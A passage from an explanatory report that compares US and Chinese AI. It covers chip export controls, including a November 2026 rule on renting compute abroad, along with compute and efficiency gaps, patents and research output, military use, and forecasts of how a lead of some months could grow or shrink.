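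| Step | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open models spread | Chinese models lead in downloads, and developers have made over 100,000 versions of Qwen | Downloads don't measure regular use |
| Developers improve one another's models | DeepSeek and ByteDance have both built new models on Qwen | These are individual examples, and DeepSeek reported its own results |
| Factories use AI | A factory in Guangdong cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year | It is one factory, and Luong doesn't say whether it used an open model |
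| Factory data improve later models | AgiBot and another robot maker, Fourier, have published training data | Nobody has measured an improvement in the models |

The second loop closes only if the last step happens, and there are good reasons to doubt that it happens on a large scale. When a factory downloads Qwen and runs it privately, Alibaba doesn't automatically receive any data. OpenAI, by contrast, runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can see how people use it. Factories also have little reason to give competitors data about their production. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered", and called this a leading obstacle to better models.

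Luong presents the strongest evidence against her argument. China's success with open models hasn't clearly increased its share of the market for chatbots and other applications, where much of the money is. Business customers may prefer American products for political and security reasons. The first loop exists, at least among developers, but the second is still mostly a plausible prediction.

### Military use

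Outsiders know little about how much either country's armed forces use AI, and unreleased Chinese models add to the uncertainty. The American military uses it mainly for intelligence and planning, largely through companies such as Palantir. China is developing autonomous drones and swarms, and its military has used DeepSeek's models in its healthcare system, according to The Cipher Brief.

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in models means little to armed forces, because they take years to put new technology into service. If the United States developed a useful model six months before China but took three years to get it to its troops, while China took two, Chinese troops would have it six months before American troops. The obstacles are mostly practical. Models need reliable data, secure computers and clear rules about who is responsible for decisions, and most military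 AI stops working without an internet connection.

The article suggests that China moves faster because the state can direct its technology companies, but gives no measurements of how long either side takes. In cyberattacks and cyberdefense, a short lead in models could matter much more, because a new model can search for software flaws as soon as it is ready. As of May 2026, JPMorganChase saw no decisive shift in the military balance from AI.

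### Do robots, patents and papers show who benefits?

China's largest leads are in things that are easy to count, such as patents. CIW reports that China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, while the United States received 12.1%. But more than half of the citations to AI patents in later patents are to American ones, which suggests that many Chinese patents have had little influence.

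China also published 17.8% of AI research papers in 2024, compared with 7.3% for the United States. Chinese papers received 20.6% of all citations and American papers 12.6%. China led in both totals, but the average American paper was cited about one and a half times as often as the average Chinese one. China also had 41 of the 100 most-cited papers, so its lead isn't only in quantity.

Even a highly cited paper or patent shows only that someone had a useful idea, which a company in any country might use. Robot installations are a more direct measure of use, but manufacturers buy robots for many reasons. The International Federation of Robotics expects labor shortages to keep driving Chinese demand, and a factory that installs a robot because it can't find a welder may only be keeping its output steady.

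The benefit of using AI would appear as higher output for the same work, better products or lower costs. JPMorganChase reported in May that productivity gains large enough to justify America's investment in AI had not yet appeared in figures for the whole economy. If they appear, they may come from different sectors in the two countries. China's lead in robotics positions it well to gain in manufacturing, while the United States has more to gain from AI that makes services more efficient. Healthcare alone is nearly a fifth of the American economy.

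## Will the gap between the two countries widen or close?

America's lead is more likely to grow than to shrink over the next year or two, because China is short of advanced chips and the United States has just made them harder to rent abroad. But China has stayed only about six months behind with far less computing power, and tighter controls remove only some of the reasons it has kept up. How much a given lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving.

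### Chips, money, electricity and people

The investment figures below come from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the electricity figures from Straight Arrow News, and the companies' spending figures from *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026). The chip comparison comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter export controls.

| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
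| Capital spending plans of large technology companies | $650 billion in 2026 (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) | Over $53 billion in three years (Alibaba) |
| Total processing power of chips made in 2026 | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: 4 |
| Electricity capacity added in 2025 | 54 gigawatts | Over 540 gigawatts |

America's largest advantage is in chips. Huawei's output is forecast to fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, according to the analysis that Anthropic cites. Huawei could still make more chips in 2027 than in 2026, because the percentage would fall if Nvidia's output grew faster than Huawei's. The comparison leaves out other chipmakers in both countries, such as Google and Amazon in the United States and Cambricon in China.

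A single Huawei chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links many chips into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work. Making the chips is a harder problem. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits. Export controls prevent the Dutch company ASML from selling these machines to China. Chinese factories instead repeat the printing steps on older machines, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of each one.

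According to Chan, these factories aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the missing machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips. Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027 and more for 2028 and 2029, but by the companies' own specifications, these chips will still trail Nvidia's best.

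American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025. That ratio exaggerates the gap because it leaves out state funding, which is important in China. The country has a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, although only part of it will go to AI. Comparing company spending avoids this omission and still shows a large gap. Alibaba plans to spend an average of about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

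America's spending also depends on investors staying optimistic. In July, the technology specialist Alvin Graylin predicted that a "major US AI bubble" would face a correction within three to 12 months, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). If he is right, American companies would have to cut back more than Chinese ones, which have less outside money to lose.

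China has a clear advantage in electricity. American data centers may use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, or about 49 gigawatts on average. China added 11 times that much generating capacity in 2025. Solar and wind farms produce much less than their full capacity on average, but power is unlikely to limit China's AI companies before chips do. In the United States, voters in both parties have opposed unlimited growth in data centers, and President Trump said in November that he would penalize companies for building them abroad (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

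The number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and it fell by 80% from 2024 to 2025 alone. The United States still has the researchers who arrived earlier, so the decline will weaken it gradually. China has plenty of talent. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as many as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, though some of them work for American companies.

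### What do American export controls cover?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Until recently, they mainly restricted where chips could be sent, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as a result.

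A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. It makes three main changes:

- **Renting abroad:** suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.
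- **Shipments to five countries:** exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.
- **Chips made to order:** foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, can no longer clear advanced chips for Chinese designers by certifying the chips themselves.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also ends an export control on the trained parameters of advanced models. The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the Biden-era regulation that contained this control.

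Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days in all, to get a license. BIS also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) considers BIS's claims about past deals contestable, but the claims may frighten suppliers even if a court would reject them. Hindustan Times reports that bankers are already reconsidering plans to finance Nvidia chips for a Singapore company that serves ByteDance.

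The rule's effect depends on enforcement. BIS will consider applications case by case and has published no criteria for approving them. According to ChinaTalk, it is uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, because Trump has since pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who stepped down as chief executive during a scandal over espionage and chips diverted to China. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centers inside the United States. Chinese companies are looking for computing power there and in Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China, but people in the industry expect them to struggle to find clusters large enough to train new models.

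Allowing rentals also had advantages for the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that they let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, brought business to American cloud providers, and gave Washington leverage because it could threaten to cut off access. Washington loses much of that leverage once it does cut off access.

### What still reaches China?

China's main legal route to American AI chips is Nvidia's H200, an older chip. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January. Sales to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The chips must also pass tests in the United States, and they face a 25% tariff when they enter the country.

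China then held up most of the chips itself. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that China let in a limited number in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them and gave no public explanation. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

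Other chips reach China illegally. In one case, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Chinese companies have built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't legally sell there. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Blackwell chips to develop their latest models. The four companies could have rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

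ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s, so China's total compute suitable for such training would be about 3.6 million H100s. These estimates are uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of all compute at more than a third, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at a quarter by the end of 2026.

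An H200 has the same raw speed as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could replace about half of the rented capacity. Beijing could therefore soften the new rule's effect by letting in chips that its companies have already bought. It has kept them out partly to protect demand for Chinese chips.

### Why hasn't more compute produced a larger lead?

Even a large advantage in compute gives a company only a limited lead in time, because the compute used to train the best models grows so fast. If it grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.5 times as useful each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues found, then effective compute grows tenfold a year. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute and equally good algorithms would be one year behind, and a company with a third would be just under six months behind.

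Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In this example, that advantage amounts to a lead of just over a year. The difference in any one training run is also smaller than the difference in national totals, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing models.

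Chinese companies have also learned to do more with each chip. Chan describes several of their methods:

- **Mixture of experts:** the model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, which saves computation.
- **Cheaper attention:** DeepSeek and Moonshot have redesigned the part of a model that relates each word to the others, so long texts need less computation and memory.
- **Less precise numbers:** storing parameters in four bits instead of 16 cuts the memory they need by three-quarters, at some cost in quality.

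Publishing these methods helps other Chinese companies, such as Z.ai, which has adopted DeepSeek's version of attention. But American companies can read the same papers, so efficiency narrows the gap only where Chinese companies are ahead or American companies have less need to economize.

Distillation, which here means training a model on American models' answers, has also helped Chinese labs. Chan and Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, both think it explains only part of China's progress. Neaher gives more credit to the talent and resources behind Kimi K3. Anthropic puts much more weight on distillation and on chips obtained through loopholes, though it accepts that China has world-class researchers.

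Closing the loopholes should make China fall behind if Anthropic is right, but the effect will be smaller if Chinese companies have kept up mainly through efficiency. People familiar with the matter say DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, so that model's performance should provide some evidence. If V5 stays within six months of the best American model, that would show China can keep up without Nvidia chips, at least for one model.

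ChinaTalk estimates that the new rule will give the United States six more months of lead in compute if the Commerce Department enforces it. The lead in models wouldn't necessarily grow by the same amount. In the example with tenfold annual growth, a company that lost a third of its compute would fall only about two months further behind. The loss would be larger if Chinese companies had planned to rent many more chips. The Institute for Progress expected rented chips to provide a third of China's compute by the end of 2027.

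In the longer term, the controls could also help China's chipmakers by giving them customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips made up 41% of it in 2025. Chan therefore expects the controls to slow China in the near term but perhaps speed up its chip industry later. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its large chip programs years before the controls and still hasn't caught up. Market share doesn't show which view is right, because Chinese companies would gain share whenever Nvidia couldn't sell, even if their chips were no better.

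### Will compute matter more when AI does the research?

Anthropic argues that a lead in compute turns into a lead in algorithms, because a company with more chips can test more ideas. The argument is stronger if AI also does the researchers' work, because more chips would then increase both terms in Cotra's formula for research speed, √(labor × experimental compute).

Suppose two companies have equally good researchers, but one has ten times as much compute for experiments. It finds better algorithms about 3.2 times as fast (√10). Now suppose AI does all the research, and the company can also run ten times as many AI researchers. Its advantages in researchers and compute are multiplied under the square root, so it works ten times as fast (√(10 × 10)).

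The formula leaves out the spread of ideas between companies. If a tenfold advantage in compute made American companies find algorithms 3.2 times as fast, and they kept all their discoveries secret, China should have fallen steadily further behind. It hasn't, so much of what American companies learn probably reaches Chinese ones through papers, released models and people who change jobs. The American advantage in experimental compute may also be smaller than tenfold.

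Automated research could make secrecy easier, because fewer people would need to know about each discovery and companies could use their best models internally before releasing them. But Chinese companies could also use any American models they could access for their own research. Compute should matter more than it does now, but its effect on the gap depends on how long discoveries stay private.

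### What is a lead of a few months worth?

A lead in months can be converted into a difference in ability if that ability grows at a steady rate. If it doubles every *D* months, a follower that is *L* months behind trails by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months more recently. The last column shows what would happen if AI research sped up and the doubling time fell to two months.

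| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2x | 1.4x | 2x |
| 6 months | 1.8x | 2.8x | 8x |
| 7 months | 2x | 3.4x | 11x |
| 12 months | 3.3x | 8x | 64x |

Suppose the leading country's best model can do tasks that take a person 40 hours. A rival six months behind could do tasks of about 22 hours at the slowest rate, 14 hours at the middle rate and five hours at the fastest. Faster progress therefore makes the same lag more serious, and a shorter lag doesn't always mean the rival is catching up. If the doubling time fell from four months to two and China's lag fell from six months to three, the leading model could still do tasks 2.8 times as long as China's best model could.

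A short lead could be decisive if the leader uses it to automate AI research first. In a simple example, both countries' models double in ability every four months, and China is six months behind. American companies then automate their research, which cuts their models' doubling time to two months, and China does the same six months later. The gap grows from 2.8x to 8x during those six months, then stays there because both countries are again improving at the same rate. It would keep growing only if the leader continued to accelerate, or if China's shortage of chips made its automated research slower.

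The leader could also use those months to do something hard to reverse. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. A country that gets such a model first can repair its own software before a rival has an equally good tool for attacking it. Anthropic says a Chinese company with the same lead would have given Beijing first use of the model against American systems.

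For many other purposes, six months is too short to matter, because armed forces and large companies often take years to adopt new technology. Anthropic thinks armed forces could start using new AI abilities within weeks. That is plausible for software that runs on existing computers and drones, but new weapons and factories take much longer to build.

A large multiple may also make little practical difference. If the American model can do 800-hour tasks and the Chinese one 100-hour tasks, both can do two weeks of office work, but only the American one can take on a project of several months. Chinese developers will probably reach 800 hours too, and they will already know from the American model that it is possible. A six-month lead is therefore most valuable if automated research accelerates sharply and the leader acts quickly, but neither is certain.

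### Who do forecasters expect to lead?

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028 but doesn't give either a probability. In the first, the United States cuts off China's access to smuggled and rented chips and limits distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States leaves those loopholes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and supports the policies that produce the first scenario, so its paper is partly an argument for those policies.

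The first scenario would be a clear break with the past. From 2023 to mid-2026, China's lag stayed at six or seven months on average, so the two countries were advancing at about the same pace. Over two years, a six-month lag would grow to 12 months if Chinese companies advanced at three-quarters of the American pace, and to 24 months only if they advanced at a quarter of it.

An American acceleration could produce such a break. If American companies doubled their speed today and Chinese companies did not speed up, the lag would stay at six months for half a year, then grow by half a month every month, reaching 15 months by two years from today. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes this more plausible, but OpenAI reported only a small acceleration, and Chinese companies may speed up their research with AI too.

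Events since Anthropic published its paper in May have moved somewhat toward its first scenario. BIS has restricted rentals, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s. On November 20 Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, although he added that China would then make its own. If the Commerce Department enforces the new rule, a lead of about a year in 2028 seems possible. A two-year lead would require China to slow down far more than any evidence so far suggests.

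The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that a Chinese company would overtake American companies on a major leaderboard. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* explains that, for the prediction to come true, the company must rank first for general ability on a widely followed leaderboard, such as Arena's or Artificial Analysis's, and stay there through routine updates. Ranking first in one skill, as Kimi K3 did in front-end coding, doesn't count.

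A Chinese company could meet this test without China leading overall. State of AI estimates the gap at about one release cycle, so a strong Chinese model released shortly before the next American ones might take first place for a few weeks. State of AI acknowledges that this would not settle the competition, but expects it to change which models governments and companies buy.

Some people building China's models are less optimistic. When CNN asked Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, how likely China was to overtake the United States within three to five years, he said "below 20 percent" and called even 20 percent very optimistic. Anthropic also cites executives at Chinese AI companies who fear that a shortage of compute will leave them further behind. These executives have a reason to stress the shortage if they want Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips, but their view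 fits the figures on chip production.

### What would a pause or an agreement change?

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. If every leading American company stopped improving its models for three months and Chinese companies carried on, a six-month lead would shrink to three months. If ability doubles every four months, the gap in ability would fall from 2.8x to 1.7x.

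The published lag would not immediately show an American pause. It measures how long ago American models first passed the current Chinese level, and it would stay at six months until Chinese models reached the level at which the Americans paused. A pause would show up sooner in the gap in benchmark points, because the American score would stop rising.

OpenAI's pauses should matter less than this example suggests, because its American competitors could continue. Delaying a release also differs from stopping training, because a company that finishes a model and keeps it private, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, may lose customers but keeps its technical lead. It also gives Chinese companies nothing new to distill.

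If both countries slowed down, the American lead would last longer. If ability doubled every eight months in both countries instead of every four, the gap would still be 2.8x, but China would be 12 months behind instead of six. The United States could slow down without giving up its advantage if it could check that China was slowing down too. Anthropic argues that a large lead makes safety agreements with China easier to reach, because companies in a close race feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly.

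So far the two governments have agreed on little that would affect the pace. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what these would cover or when they would start.

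The new chip rule came out in the same week as that meeting. China's Ministry of Commerce said the restrictions went against what the two leaders had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). For now, the chip controls are much more likely than the talks to change the gap.
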